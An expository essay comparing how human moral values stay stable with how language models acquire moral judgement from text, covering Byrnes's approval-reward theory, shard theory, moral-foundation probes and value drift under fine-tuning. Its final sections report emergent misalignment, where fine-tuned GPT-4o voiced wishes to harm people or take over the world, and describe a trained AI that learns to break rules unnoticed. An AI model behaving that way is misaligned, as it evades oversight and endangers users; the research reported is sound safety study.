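Byrnes has proposed a mechanism by which inherited drives could shape moral values. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he divides the brain into two parts. The learning part, which includes the cortex, builds a model of the world from experience, almost from scratch. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, consists of circuits specified by the genes. For example, one group of cells in the hypothalamus seems to respond to undernourishment by causing hunger, making food rewarding, and reducing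 growth, fertility and sensitivity to pain. The animal can learn where to find food, so the genes don't have to specify that.

Byrnes thinks experience changes beliefs and desires separately. Someone who finds out that Kampala is the capital of Uganda has a new belief but wants nothing new. A woman who tries choir singing and loves it has a new desire to sing, which may fade if she becomes depressed and stops enjoying it. Rewards from the steering part drive this second kind of learning, which never stops. A mouse that has learned to associate a smell with cheese will lose interest in the smell once cheese no longer follows it. On this account, a value lasts because a person's drives and surroundings keep rewarding it, and what the person learned as a child matters less.

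Byrnes is quite sure that one of the inherited drives is a desire to be liked and admired. Small children crave admiration before it brings them any obvious benefit, and adults crave it from people who can do nothing for them. Byrnes would be more pleased to hear that Tom Hanks secretly thought well of him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do more for his career. He thinks the desire exists in every culture but varies in strength, as sensitivity to pain does, and that some psychopaths apparently lack it. An empiricist could explain most of this as learning. Praise comes with comfort and attention from the first months of life, so a child could learn to want it for its own sake, and learned tastes also vary widely.

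An inherited circuit for approval would have to respond to ideas that people learn. Suppose an acquaintance called Rita hurts Byrnes with a remark about politics that implies he is stupid. He learned who Rita is and what her words mean during his own life, so no gene could specify in advance which of his brain cells would represent them. Byrnes suggests that the brain solves this problem because thinking about other people's feelings overlaps with thinking about one's own. When a man sees someone punched in the stomach, his thoughts partly match those he would have if he had been punched, so a faint version of his own cringe reaches the steering part of his brain. An inherited circuit could detect such faint reactions and respond with sympathy, envy or gloating.

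Rodent experiments show that groups of cells in the hypothalamus can control inborn social reactions, which makes circuits like these plausible. These circuits are still hypothetical in humans, and Byrnes offers his descriptions as sketches of what neuroscientists should look for.

### Approval without an audience

Approval Reward is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. Tom feels good if his friend Zoe looks pleased with what he is doing, and bad if she looks annoyed. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes argues that the reward generalises to times when Tom only imagines what Zoe would think. When Tom finds a wallet on an empty path, the thought of returning it might make him feel proud, because people he admires would admire him for it. Byrnes thinks such rewards probably occur thousands of times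 a day.

Most rewards wouldn't have this effect. Byrnes expects that if someone secretly pressed a reward button whenever they noticed a robot following the rules, the robot would come to want to be seen following them. Approval Reward is different because it responds to a person's own thoughts, which are there whether or not anyone is looking. It could also keep people working towards distant goals. Someone saving for a car can feel proud of each deposit and tell her friends about it, so she doesn't have to wait three months for her reward.

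In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes considers both sides of whether people can stay virtuous without an audience. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines someone catching him and feels ashamed, which might not happen if discovery were inconceivable. People also behave worse when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others. But he worries about being discovered even when the other person wouldn't much mind the lie, while he will happily annoy people by disagreeing with them in public if he is sure he's right. This suggests that he cares more about being an honest person than about avoiding disapproval. Some people even care how they would look to a cartoon character, who can never find out what they did. Byrnes concludes that virtuous motives can survive extreme differences in power, but only if they develop in the right way.

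If so, Approval Reward would explain why people's values persist over time and why they resist temptation in private. A rival explanation, that only reputation keeps people honest, predicts that they will become dishonest once they are certain nobody can find out. An experiment to distinguish the two would have to make participants certain of this, which is difficult because most will suspect that the experimenter is watching.

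Approval Reward protects values much less when the pressure comes from the people whose approval matters. A drive for approval would help explain why so many of Milgram's volunteers obeyed an experimenter who plainly wanted them to continue, and why so few obeyed once others refused.

How long a value lasts may also depend on how someone came to be proud of it. Byrnes imagines Bob, who is proud of being a wine connoisseur. Bob might have taken up wine because people he admires love it, or he might have loved the taste first and come to admire others who share it. Byrnes traces his own scrupulous honesty to a similar personal preference, a strong dislike of feeling confused. After moving to a town of beer drinkers, Bob should lose his pride sooner if it began with other people's enthusiasm. If approval keeps values steady, people should change whom they admire before they change what they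 value.

Byrnes also argues that Approval Reward doesn't by itself make people want to preserve their present values. Someone who wants to cure cancer has a reason to keep wanting it, because she is less likely to find a cure if she stops. Approval Reward provides no such reason, since it makes people want to have whatever desires would impress those they admire. If they admire open-mindedness, they can be proud of changing their values. Radical teenagers do sometimes tell their friends to shoot them if they ever become conservative, but Approval Reward would encourage people to guard their values this way only if they admire constancy.

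### Omega and the aliens

If thoughts can be rewarding or unpleasant in themselves, people might care about others whom they will never meet. Byrnes explores this in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, an essay on how far training should shape the desires of an artificial general intelligence (AGI). He imagines that an all-powerful being called Omega offers him a button. If he presses it, Omega will prevent 100,000 people from catching HIV, but a slightly annoying speck of dust will land in the eye of an intelligent alien. The alien is so far away that nothing there can ever affect Byrnes, and nobody will ever know. Byrnes presses the button. Omega comes back every day with a worse offer, and by the tenth day Byrnes refuses to vaporise a planet of billions of peaceful aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for his spouse.

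Byrnes compares himself with a laboratory AI whose rewards depend only on its visible behavior. When the AI breaks a minor rule unnoticed and achieves its goal, training strengthens its tendency to break rules unnoticed. The violations grow until the AI is ready to do something catastrophic. Pressing the button worked out well for Byrnes on the first day, so one might expect his behavior to worsen in the same way.

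He says he doesn't because, if he pressed the later buttons, he would know about the aliens' suffering even though nobody would find out what he had done. Thinking about it would be as real a displeasure to him as stubbing his toe. The AI is penalized only if someone catches it.

Byrnes thinks compassion begins with inborn detectors for human faces, voices and touch, so it is puzzling that a person could feel compassion for aliens, who may have no faces or human voices. He suggests that while these detectors respond to someone nearby, the brain trains a more flexible detector, which learns to recognise people in other ways. When nobody is there, this detector stops learning but keeps working, so it can respond to the idea of someone in pain. People would therefore learn compassion around others without unlearning it when alone, and most would not gradually learn to cheat friends who aren't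 there.

In July 2026 Byrnes corrected the lesson he had drawn from this. He still thinks the details are right, but he now considers it unhelpful to associate the pause in learning with kindness, as he had come to do. He refuses Omega's later offers because his reward depends on the right thing, which is whether he believes the aliens are happy. A pause in learning produces only things like phobias and risk aversion. A man who panics at the thought of spiders may meet thousands of harmless ones without becoming calmer, because his panic keeps confirming that they are frightening.

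The correction matters less for stability than for kindness. Phobias are among the most stable attitudes, but they aren't kind. If the brain does pause this kind of learning, the pause could help explain why compassion lasts, but it could make a cruel attitude last just as well, so it doesn't explain why people are compassionate in the first place.

The Omega case is also only one man's prediction of what he would do. Byrnes accepts that some people would keep pressing, and he treats human kindness as proof that such motives are possible, without claiming they are common. He believes people constantly decide, mostly without realising it, whether to empathise with someone or shut them out, and that they tend to do whichever feels better. Even a kind person's compassion could therefore be very steady towards friends and unreliable towards anyone it is comfortable to ignore.

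Where it works, this mechanism explains how a value extends to new cases, such as invisible aliens, from whom nobody learns compassion. But someone could also refuse Omega's offer on principle. To separate the two explanations, researchers could study people who endorse the principle but feel little at the thought of distant suffering. If these people behave as well as everyone else when doing so requires a sacrifice, the feeling is unnecessary. Psychopaths often know what is wrong without caring, which suggests that the feeling is necessary.

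### How much can genes specify?

The difficulty with Rita's remark applies to every learned idea. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued this in 2022 by comparing the genome with a programmer who wants to build an AI that values trees. The AI will learn some concept of a tree, but the programmer can't know before training where in the network the concept will form, and so can't attach a reward to it. For the same reason, genes can't attach fear to the idea of death. They can wire up a response to signals from the eye, which arrive along predictable paths, but different people will represent death in different cells.

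Turner argues that concepts such as "person" don't form in roughly the same place in everyone's brain, because the brains of people born blind are organised very differently. If caring about others depended on a circuit aimed at the concept's usual location, blind people shouldn't care about others, but they do. He infers that genes supply fairly simple machinery, such as crude rewards and settings that control learning.

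Critics reply that evolution found ways around the problem. Animals had circuits for hunger and fear long before they had a large cortex, and the cortex learns partly by predicting signals from the body, so the thought of a dangerous man with a knife is already connected to the older fear circuits. Inborn circuits can also train learned ones. A gosling will follow whatever suitable object it sees between 13 and 16 hours after hatching. Byrnes suggests that a crude inborn detector picks out something roughly like a mother, a second detector learns what that object looks like, and then the learning stops permanently. The gosling usually attaches to its mother, but it can attach to a boot. The permanent end to learning would explain why the attachment is so hard to change even though it is learned. Turner accepts that crude signals can guide learning. But the gosling's detector responds to what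 the gosling sees, so the example doesn't show that genes can locate an abstract idea.

Turner and Quintin Pope later developed shard theory, which holds that values grow out of crude rewards. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner worked, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile triggers a reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. This creates a "friendship-shard", an influence on decisions that activates in certain situations, such as when the friend is nearby.

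Values that form like this could help sustain themselves. A man who values a friendship will seek out his friend, which leads to more smiles, and he may turn down a job that would leave him no time for her. One supporter of shard theory uses similar reasoning to explain why people don't want a wire in their brain's reward centres, even when they know it would feel wonderful. They judge the idea by the values they already have, and they value their friends and children more than the feeling of reward.

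Shard theory can therefore explain why values persist over time and show some resistance to further learning. It also predicts that values have less influence outside the situations that activate them. It allows for more lasting effects of early experience than Byrnes does. He thinks people only occasionally get stuck with what they learned when young, citing identical twins who grow up in different families but still have very similar personalities. Researchers could test this by comparing adults with similar temperaments and adult lives whose childhoods rewarded different things. If their values still differ, Byrnes is underestimating early learning.

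The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objects that shard theory understates the role of genes. Twin studies find that moral, political and religious values are all partly heritable. Heritability also tends to rise with age, whereas Miller would expect it to fall if genes only set up basic rewards and experience did the rest. He also thinks Turner's argument would wrongly imply that genes can't build spines. Genes have no more access to a finished spine than to a finished idea, but natural selection keeps the gene variants that work.

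Pope was surprised by this objection, because he already guessed that genes account for about half of the variation in values. Shard theory is about how genes influence values, and is compatible with a large influence. Turner gives the example of mathematical ability, which is heritable even though evolution is unlikely to have hard-coded it. Byrnes can also explain the rise with age. A girl might have a temperament that suits authoritarian politics but never hear an authoritarian argument in her sheltered childhood. As an adult, she is much more likely to hear one and to find it convincing.

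These replies answer the objection from heritability, since heritability doesn't show how genes produce the differences between people. Miller's comparison with spines also fails, because a spine grows in the same place in everyone, while each person has to learn the idea of death. He is right, though, and Turner agrees, that evolution can produce a reliable tendency without a circuit for the idea behind it. For example, jumping spiders have extra eyes that detect predators coming from behind, which help them survive without any concept of death.

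Byrnes's example of the girl is the most useful part of this dispute for understanding stability. If people gradually find ways of life that suit their inherited temperaments, those temperaments could bring their values back to a baseline after an upheaval. In that case, identical twins who go through very different upheavals should later become similar in their values again, and more so than fraternal twins.

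### Culture and argument

Human drives can't have changed much in the past three centuries, but moral views have. For most of recorded history, people with ordinary feelings for their families and friends lived alongside slaves and saw little wrong with it. Parliament abolished the British slave trade in 1807, after a public campaign of about twenty years. Some of Byrnes's critics conclude from cases like this that people learn much of their morality from their culture through language, and extend it by reasoning. Concern for distant strangers may develop in the same way. A student might coolly accept an argument that suffering matters equally wherever it happens, and start to feel distress at a famine abroad only after holding that belief for years.

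Byrnes answers that innate drives determine which parts of a culture people absorb. People copy the habits and preferences of those they admire, and they join movements that appeal to something they already feel, such as compassion, indignation or spite. A movement to make sure that trees have an even number of leaves would appeal to none of these feelings, and nobody has ever founded one. But he allows that hatred of foreigners draws on innate feelings just as charity does, and that the drives may not determine which of the two prevails.

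This is a real weakness in his answer, because drives that can support both slavery and its abolition can't explain why abolition succeeded when it did. The cultural account explains the timing better. It also explains how a judgment can outlive the people who first argued for it, since laws and schools pass it on. It has more trouble explaining why people act on the morality they learn. Someone can know a culture's rules without caring about them, and a wish to be like the people they admire would give them a reason to care.

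Learned principles are most useful for extending values to new cases. An abolitionist who believes that nobody may own another person can condemn a plantation without meeting the people enslaved there. Principles are less reliable for keeping values steady, because someone who was persuaded by one argument can be persuaded again by a better one. To find out whether reasoning or admiration matters more, researchers could give people the same argument from a speaker they admire or from one they dislike, and ask for their views again a year later. If reasoning matters more, the speaker should make little difference.

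### Other people, and the limits of the brain

Human values may also be steady for reasons that have little to do with moral feeling. People depend on others for food, work and protection, and someone who cheats everyone will soon find that nobody will deal with them. Cheats also risk exposure and punishment, and one person can seldom overpower a society that wants to stop them. One critic of the Omega case thinks these facts explain more good behaviour than compassion does. He points out that states and companies with no higher authority to fear have often behaved appallingly, as in the colonisation of Africa, and Byrnes agrees.

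Reputation and punishment help people behave well under pressure as long as others can hold them to account, but they affect people's actions more than their judgments or desires. If a clerk has handled cash honestly for years under regular audits, ending the audits would show whether he had any reason to be honest besides fear of getting caught. Rulers who escape all checks face a similar test, and many fail it. Byrnes offers Lee Kuan Yew as a partial exception, who in his opinion stayed fairly sane and humble while leading Singapore for three decades. The exception is only partial because Lee's power was great but never absolute.

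Institutions can't run on fear of punishment alone. A family that installs a burglar alarm has to trust the alarm company, and anyone who inspects the company has to be trustworthy too. Some cryptocurrency enthusiasts have tried to design organisations that assume anybody might be a thief. Byrnes thinks these organisations have achieved little in a decade beyond their own online projects, and hackers have occasionally drained their funds. If most people behaved well only when watched, there would never be enough trustworthy people to watch them. Institutions probably make honest people steadier, but they need many fairly honest people to begin with.

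People also learn slowly. A character takes years to form, and a single conversation or a bad week at work rarely undoes it. This gives friends time to object and the person time to leave bad company, but it doesn't protect values against years of bad influence. If slow learning is the main reason values last, the length of time someone spends in bad company should matter more than how much she admires the people in it, whereas Approval Reward predicts that admiration matters more.

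Finally, nobody can rewrite a brain at will. Parents can't reward a child's private thoughts, because they can't see them, and a dishonest employer can't directly weaken an accountant's scruples. Byrnes notes in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that brain surgery is much harder than editing a program. This difficulty protects people's values from others, but it also prevents people from fixing their own values in place. Byrnes avoids cigarettes so that he won't become addicted, but he couldn't smoke them and turn off the learning that would make him want more.

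Drugs that interfere with the brain's rewards can change how people behave. Some people with Parkinson's disease begin to gamble compulsively when they take medicines that mimic dopamine, a chemical involved in reward, and often stop when they come off the drug. Their genes, upbringing and friends are the same as before. Inherited structure may help explain why human values last, but it operates in a brain that other people can't easily edit and in a society where nearly everyone needs the goodwill of others.

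## Can moral judgement be learned from text alone?

A language model has no inherited drives and doesn't depend on its neighbours' goodwill, so any moral judgement it shows must come from training. If text is enough to produce sound moral judgements, then a machine doesn't need innate moral structure to judge right from wrong. It is harder to say whether we can infer anything about people from this. Linguists have had the same argument about grammar, with more experimental evidence.

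### What learning grammar proves

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) distinguishes two claims made by nativists about language. The stronger claim is that no amount of language could teach grammar to a learner with no built-in grammatical knowledge. The weaker one is that the language children actually hear isn't enough to teach such a learner grammar. Large language models are strong evidence against the stronger claim, because their grammar is almost flawless although nobody built any into them.

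Language models are much less effective as evidence against the weaker claim, because they learn from far more language than children do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models* cites an estimate that children hear between two and seven million words a year. According to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), a 13-year-old may have encountered about 100 million words, while Meta used about 15 trillion tokens to train its Llama 3 models. Even though tokens are a little shorter than words, that is more than 100,000 times as much language as the child encountered.

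Researchers have therefore tried training small models on only as much language as a child gets. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) used 10, 30 and 50 million words, roughly the range children might hear by the age of five. About three quarters of it was transcribed speech. The researchers then removed the sentences that would most directly teach certain rules that nativists think children couldn't learn from what they hear. For example, English speakers turn "the man who is tall is happy" into a question by moving the second "is" to the front. Moving the first would give "is the man who tall is happy?" A model passed an item if it assigned the correct sentence a higher probability than the incorrect one, so guessing would score 50%.

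Trained on only 10 million words, transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, beat chance on all four types of rule. But on the rule for questions they scored just 55.7%, and 53.8% with 50 million words. Children apply this rule consistently from about age four and a half. The remaining sentences evidently contained some information about the rule, but the models learned much less from it than a child does. Yang and colleagues also gave models biases meant to help them learn, such as a short memory like a young child's. These made the models better at grammar in general, but didn't consistently help with these rules.

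Even these comparisons may favor the models. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) point out in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* that researchers usually run the same text through a model several times, sometimes ten, while a child hears it once. They also describe BabyLM, a yearly competition to train models on at most 100 million words. In one year, only about 10% of the winning model's training text was speech addressed to children. They conclude that models trained on realistic material generally don't reach human level.

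If a model did reach human-level moral judgement from text alone, that would prove only that such learning is possible, since children might learn some other way. Nativists raise the same objection to Nichols's account of moral learning.

### Verdicts from people who have feelings

Fu applies the argument from language models to morality. In 2023 Fu told OpenAI's GPT-4 about committing plagiarism. The model identified the wrong as dishonesty and advised Fu to retract the paper and apologise. Fu takes such answers as evidence that a general-purpose learner can acquire moral norms without an innate moral faculty.

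This is a fair existence proof, but text makes morality much easier to learn than a child's experience does. People seldom write down which sentences are ungrammatical, so a model has to infer that from the sentences they write, but they often condemn bad behaviour in novels, court reports, advice columns and online arguments. A child may have to infer the difference between doing harm and allowing it from a few scoldings. A large model's training text includes philosophers' explanations of the difference, and probably many discussions of the trolley problem. When Fu described the trolley case to GPT-4, it identified the problem and listed the theories that apply to it, though Fu admits this might be mere association.

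The people who wrote these verdicts also had human emotions. If humans inherit a tendency to feel distress when others suffer, that distress leads them to condemn cruelty in writing. A model that learns to predict what they write then condemns cruelty too, even if nothing in it works like the distress.

A model that learns from text that cruelty is wrong doesn't show that people lack an innate aversion to it. A model can also learn from text that rotten meat is disgusting and that stubbing a toe hurts, but that doesn't mean humans have to learn disgust and pain. Human writing will be just as full of compassion whether Haidt is right that compassion has an innate basis or Prinz is right that parents instil moral attitudes by working on ordinary emotions, so the model will learn the same thing in either case.

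So models don't easily prove empiricists right. But the human origin of the text doesn't support the poverty of the stimulus argument either, because that argument is about what children could learn from adults, who also already have moral emotions. A model trained only on the kind of thing adults say around children might still come to treat a rule against breaking toys as covering acts but not omissions. That would be good evidence that children could learn this without an innate moral bias, whatever first led adults to have such rules.

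Researchers could test this with a moral version of Yang's experiment. They could remove every passage that contrasts doing harm with allowing it from 50 million words of everyday speech, then see whether a model trained on the rest still distinguishes the two. Such an experiment could not reveal where human morality originally came from, because that would require a large body of text by writers with no human inheritance, and no such text exists.

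The same reasoning counts against the idea that models start from nothing. They have no innate moral structure, but before post-training begins they have already learned from an enormous record of what people, who may have such structure, approve of and condemn. Developers don't have to explain to a pretrained model that people hate betrayal. This makes it harder to defend the fourth premise of the argument that AI values must be less stable, which is that nothing in a model serves the function of inherited moral structure.

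How much moral judgement a model can learn from text depends on whether it stores individual verdicts or learns something general about what makes people object to an action. A model that had only stored verdicts would struggle with new cases, much as a pupil who has only memorised the times tables up to twelve can't multiply 13 by 17. Human writing describes so many different situations that storing verdicts separately would be a poor way to predict it, so models probably learn something general. But what they learn might not have the same limits as human compassion, and the differences would show up mainly in unfamiliar cases.

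### Moral categories inside the network

Researchers can look for this general learning inside the network. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents the text as a long list of numbers called activations. If a model has a general notion of betrayal, for example, its activations should change in a similar way when it reads about very different betrayals.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for five of Haidt's foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They used seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each both before and after post-training, which makes 14 in all. They wrote or collected about 200 short scenarios for each foundation, and as many about harmless breaches of convention. For care, they averaged the activations that the care scenarios produced and subtracted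 the average for a contrasting set:

v = mean(care scenarios) − mean(contrasting scenarios)

The result, v, is a direction among the activations, and the further a new text's activations lie along it, the more strongly the model represents that text as being about care. Yu and colleagues checked the directions on Reddit posts that people had already sorted by foundation, without showing the models the labels. To pass, a direction had to score a relevant post above a comparison post more than 55% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. In the seven models that had only been pretrained, all 35 combinations of model and foundation passed, though some of the separations were weak.

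Post-training changed these directions but didn't create them. It made care more distinct in one of the Llama models, and made all five foundations less distinct in one of the Qwen models. Developers who start with similar moral representations can evidently change them in quite different ways.

A direction could exist without affecting anything the model does. To find out, Yu and colleagues changed the activations while the models answered a moral questionnaire:

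h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original list of activations, and α sets how far to push it along the direction v. In 68 of 70 combinations, the answers moved roughly in proportion to α. Pushing towards care made a model rate care as more important, and pushing away from it had the opposite effect. The directions therefore influence what models say about morality, but the experiment doesn't show whether they influence how a model treats someone during a task.

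It also isn't surprising that researchers who look for five categories find five. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) included a useful control for this problem. The study used three small models that had only been pretrained, and six foundations, with liberty as the sixth. For each foundation, Reblitz-Richardson trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to use a model's activations to tell sentences about a moral wrong from matched neutral ones. Each probe also yields a direction, and the cosine of the angle between two directions measures how similar they are. It is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated.

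The average cosine between the six moral directions in the main model was 0.26, which means they were clearly different but had something in common. The average for six other concepts, including tense, number and formality, was only 0.013, so the moral directions don't resemble each other merely because of how probes work. The similarity might still come from emotion rather than morality, because cruelty and betrayal are upsetting as well as wrong. Probes for sad but blameless events, such as a death from old age, would help to separate the two. Reblitz-Richardson proposes a control of this kind but hasn't run it. Another AI model wrote the sentences, so the similarity could also partly reflect how that model writes about wrongdoing.

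Moral foundations theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, should form one group, and that loyalty, authority and sanctity, which hold groups together, should form another. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of this. The test was too weak to rule it out, because six foundations can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect result would occur by chance one time in ten. But the predicted division never ranked higher than fourth out of the ten. Care and sanctity, which the theory puts in different groups, grouped together most often.

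Yu and colleagues think their results support the view that morality has several distinct parts instead of being entirely about harm. They may be right, but this doesn't support the claim that the parts are innate, because networks with no innate moral modules can evidently learn from text to tell the foundations apart. If people's questionnaire answers fall into similar groups, that alone can't show that people have a module for each group.

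Both studies show that models can learn to distinguish kinds of wrongs during pretraining. In Reblitz-Richardson's main model, the probes began at chance and were about 97% accurate after the first 5,000 weight updates, long before any training to make it an assistant would begin.

### Where models and people disagree

A model can have the same moral categories as people but give them different importance. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 models to rate 116 short descriptions of bad or odd behaviour from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). In one, an employee breaches loyalty by joking with competitors about how badly his company did last year. A nationally representative sample of Americans had already rated the same descriptions.

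The models ranked the foundations in roughly the same order as the Americans did, but on average they rated breaches of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and breaches of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. The gap was widest for loyalty. Models from the same company tended to give similar ratings, and OpenAI's were especially lenient on disloyalty. For almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the human ratings than the smaller and older ones.

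Kirgis found that models that predict text better are less like people in their moral judgements, the opposite of what we would expect if models simply absorbed human morality from text. One explanation is post-training, which would account for the resemblance between models from the same company. For example, developers train assistants to be honest, which can conflict with loyalty because loyalty often requires keeping quiet about something. Kirgis couldn't test this explanation because the study didn't compare the same models before and after post-training. Another possibility is that the models accurately reflect their training text, but the text is unrepresentative. People who write a lot online may care less about authority and sanctity than the average American.

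What models learn about morality from text leaves a good deal open. Models from different companies can all recognise disloyalty but still disagree about how much it matters. The moral categories seem to be canalised, meaning that they develop in much the same way despite differences in training, while their relative importance varies.

### Giving the right answer

Most research on language models' morality tests whether they agree with people. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers published between 2020 and 2025 that test models' moral competence. In all but one, researchers asked models for verdicts, and in 52 they compared the answers with some standard, such as the opinions of paid volunteers or experts. But agreement can be weaker evidence of moral competence than it seems, because reasonable people disagree on many moral questions, so there is often no single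 correct answer for a model to match.

The more serious problem is that researchers nearly always tell the model what matters. A model asked whether it is wrong for a manager to hide a safety report from his staff only has to judge an act that someone has already picked out and described. An AI assistant in an office might come across the same report among hundreds of emails about invoices and holiday dates, with nobody asking a moral question. It would have to notice that the staff haven't seen the report and that this matters. Snoswell and colleagues think that whoever writes a ready-made case has already done 99% of the work for the model. They found only one paper that clearly made models pick out the morally important details for themselves, and three that tested whether a model could tell when it needed more information. None tested whether the reasons a model gave for a verdict were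 the ones that had produced it.

The debate about grammar has a similar difficulty. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, poverty of the stimulus arguments are about what speakers know, and a system could produce the right sentences without knowing the rules that people use. The studies of activations help a little, because they show that some of the knowledge behind models' moral verdicts is general. But morality also requires acting on that knowledge. Someone who knows the rules of English perfectly will normally speak good English, whereas someone who knows exactly what people consider wrong may do it anyway.

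An anthropologist can learn which insults a village avenges, and predict its feuds, without wanting to avenge anything. A pretrained model is in a somewhat similar position, since it can continue an honest woman's letter or a swindler's without being committed to the values of either. Snoswell and colleagues distinguish the ability to understand moral reasons from the ability to act on them, and they think current models' understanding is far ahead of their behaviour.

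OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, which Fu discusses, illustrate the difference between learning a moral judgement and acting on it. An early version, trained to follow instructions, identified a question about killing people as violent but answered it anyway. The released version refused. The early version had probably learned that people disapprove of murder, and further training changed how the model used that knowledge.

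### Are models like psychopaths?

Language models can be compared to psychopaths, who can often say which acts most people condemn but don't much care that those acts are wrong. A model can also say which acts people condemn, apparently without any feeling for the victim. On this view, models have learned from text to recognise what is wrong but not to care about it.

The comparison between models and psychopaths holds for moral tests. It would be foolish to release an imprisoned psychopath because he did well on a test of what most people consider wrong, and a model's good score on a similar test is equally weak evidence that it will behave well.

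But a psychopath has strong desires for money, sex, status or excitement, and little holds him back because other people's suffering hardly troubles him. A model that has only learned to predict text has no desire for money, so there may be nothing for a conscience to restrain. That doesn't guarantee safety, because training that rewards a model for finishing tasks could give it something like a desire to finish them, and then it would matter a great deal whether anything held it back. The danger would come from what the training rewarded rather than from unrestrained human desires.

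Psychopaths and models also differ in what they say. Blair's psychopathic prisoners said relatively little about victims' suffering, whereas the models in Kirgis's study judged breaches of care more severely than ordinary Americans did. This shows that the models had learned to attend to harm, at least when someone described it to them, and developers can build on that. It doesn't show that the models cared more, because they were trained on millions of explanations by people who did care.

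Models may also be easier to correct. Punishment had little effect on B.W., the callous boy with a brain malformation, but a developer can change a model's behaviour within hours by adjusting its weights. Models have nearly the opposite problem, because almost anything developers reward or penalise can change how a model behaves.

The comparison between a psychopath and a language model fails most clearly over imitation. A psychopath who acts kindly usually has to work out what kind people do and decide that it suits him to copy them. Pretraining teaches a model to continue the words of kind people, including their reasoning, their hesitation and what they did next, and post-training can make this the model's usual way of behaving. It isn't clear that a model has wishes of its own to return to, as an actor does after playing a decent man, which is a reason to doubt the pessimists' view that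 the model's kindness is a performance.

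## Do a language model's values survive further training?

If post-training makes a model usually behave kindly, further training could change how it usually behaves. Researchers can track the effects by saving a copy of the model every few hundred steps and asking each copy the same questions.

### When a model gets its opinions

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, did this with four small pretrained models, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family. They asked each copy 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration, and had it answer every question five times. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. The researchers averaged these estimates, so a model's value on immigration is three probabilities that add up to 1. Two of the researchers checked 100 of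 GPT-4o's classifications by hand and agreed with 92% of them.

They measured two things for each stance. Drift magnitude is the change in its probability over a stage of training:

M = v(end) − v(start)

Drift time is the share of the stage that passes before the stance comes close to its highest or lowest level:

η = steps to reach the extreme / total steps

If support for immigration rises from 0.30 to a peak of 0.45 by step 200 of 2,000, then M is 0.15 and η is 0.1.

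The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on examples of good replies. Some models learned from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an OpenAI chatbot, and others from Alpaca, a set of tasks and answers that another model wrote. WildChat made the smaller Llama model much more neutral on immigration (M = 0.38), mostly in the first tenth of the stage (η = 0.09). Alpaca left the same model's neutrality almost unchanged and raised its support by 0.15. The models were copying the data, since 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. Yet people mostly use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions rather than to give them opinions.

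The next stage was preference training on pairs of answers. Bhatia and colleagues tried three methods on two popular datasets and concluded that this stage changes values very little. Some changes were larger than that suggests. On climate change, one method raised support by 0.27 and another by 0.20. But the changes were usually smaller, probably because the preferred and rejected answers differed mainly in style. When the researchers built 9,453 pairs in which the two answers took opposite sides, the DPO method raised support for immigration by 0.53. The PPO method still changed almost nothing, because its formula penalises a model for moving away from its starting point. So the values lasted through ordinary preference training because of the data and the method used.

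In 2026 Josh Engels and colleagues reported a similar pattern for the safety of Google's Gemini models. But a model may answer neutrally about immigration only because it has learned to avoid controversy, and neither drift measure covers what a model does during a task.

Training on factual material can shift values too. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VISA*, fine-tuned three models on mathematics, medicine and law, then scored their answers on scales that social scientists use to compare national cultures. The scores changed sharply. Chen and colleagues attribute this to biases hidden in the material. A family law textbook could well contain such biases, but mathematical material is less likely to. Since the same weights serve many purposes, training may also have changed the models' values as a side effect of teaching them the subject.

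### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, with answers that contained security flaws and didn't mention them. As a side effect, the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as saying that it wanted to harm people or take over the world. They called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it didn't appear when the code was secure or when the requests presented the flawed code as educational.

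The best-known rate, 20% of answers, comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked after seeing which ones drew interesting answers. On 48 questions they had registered in advance, the rate was 6%, so most of the model's answers were still ordinary.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) showed that the effect doesn't depend on code. Training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance also produced it. A model trained to give wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurd advice.

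To find the cause, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into many separate features that people can try to interpret. One feature stood out in all the misaligned models. In ordinary text it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They think that a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, including villains, and that fine-tuning on bad answers brings out a villain the model can already play, along with that villain's other habits.

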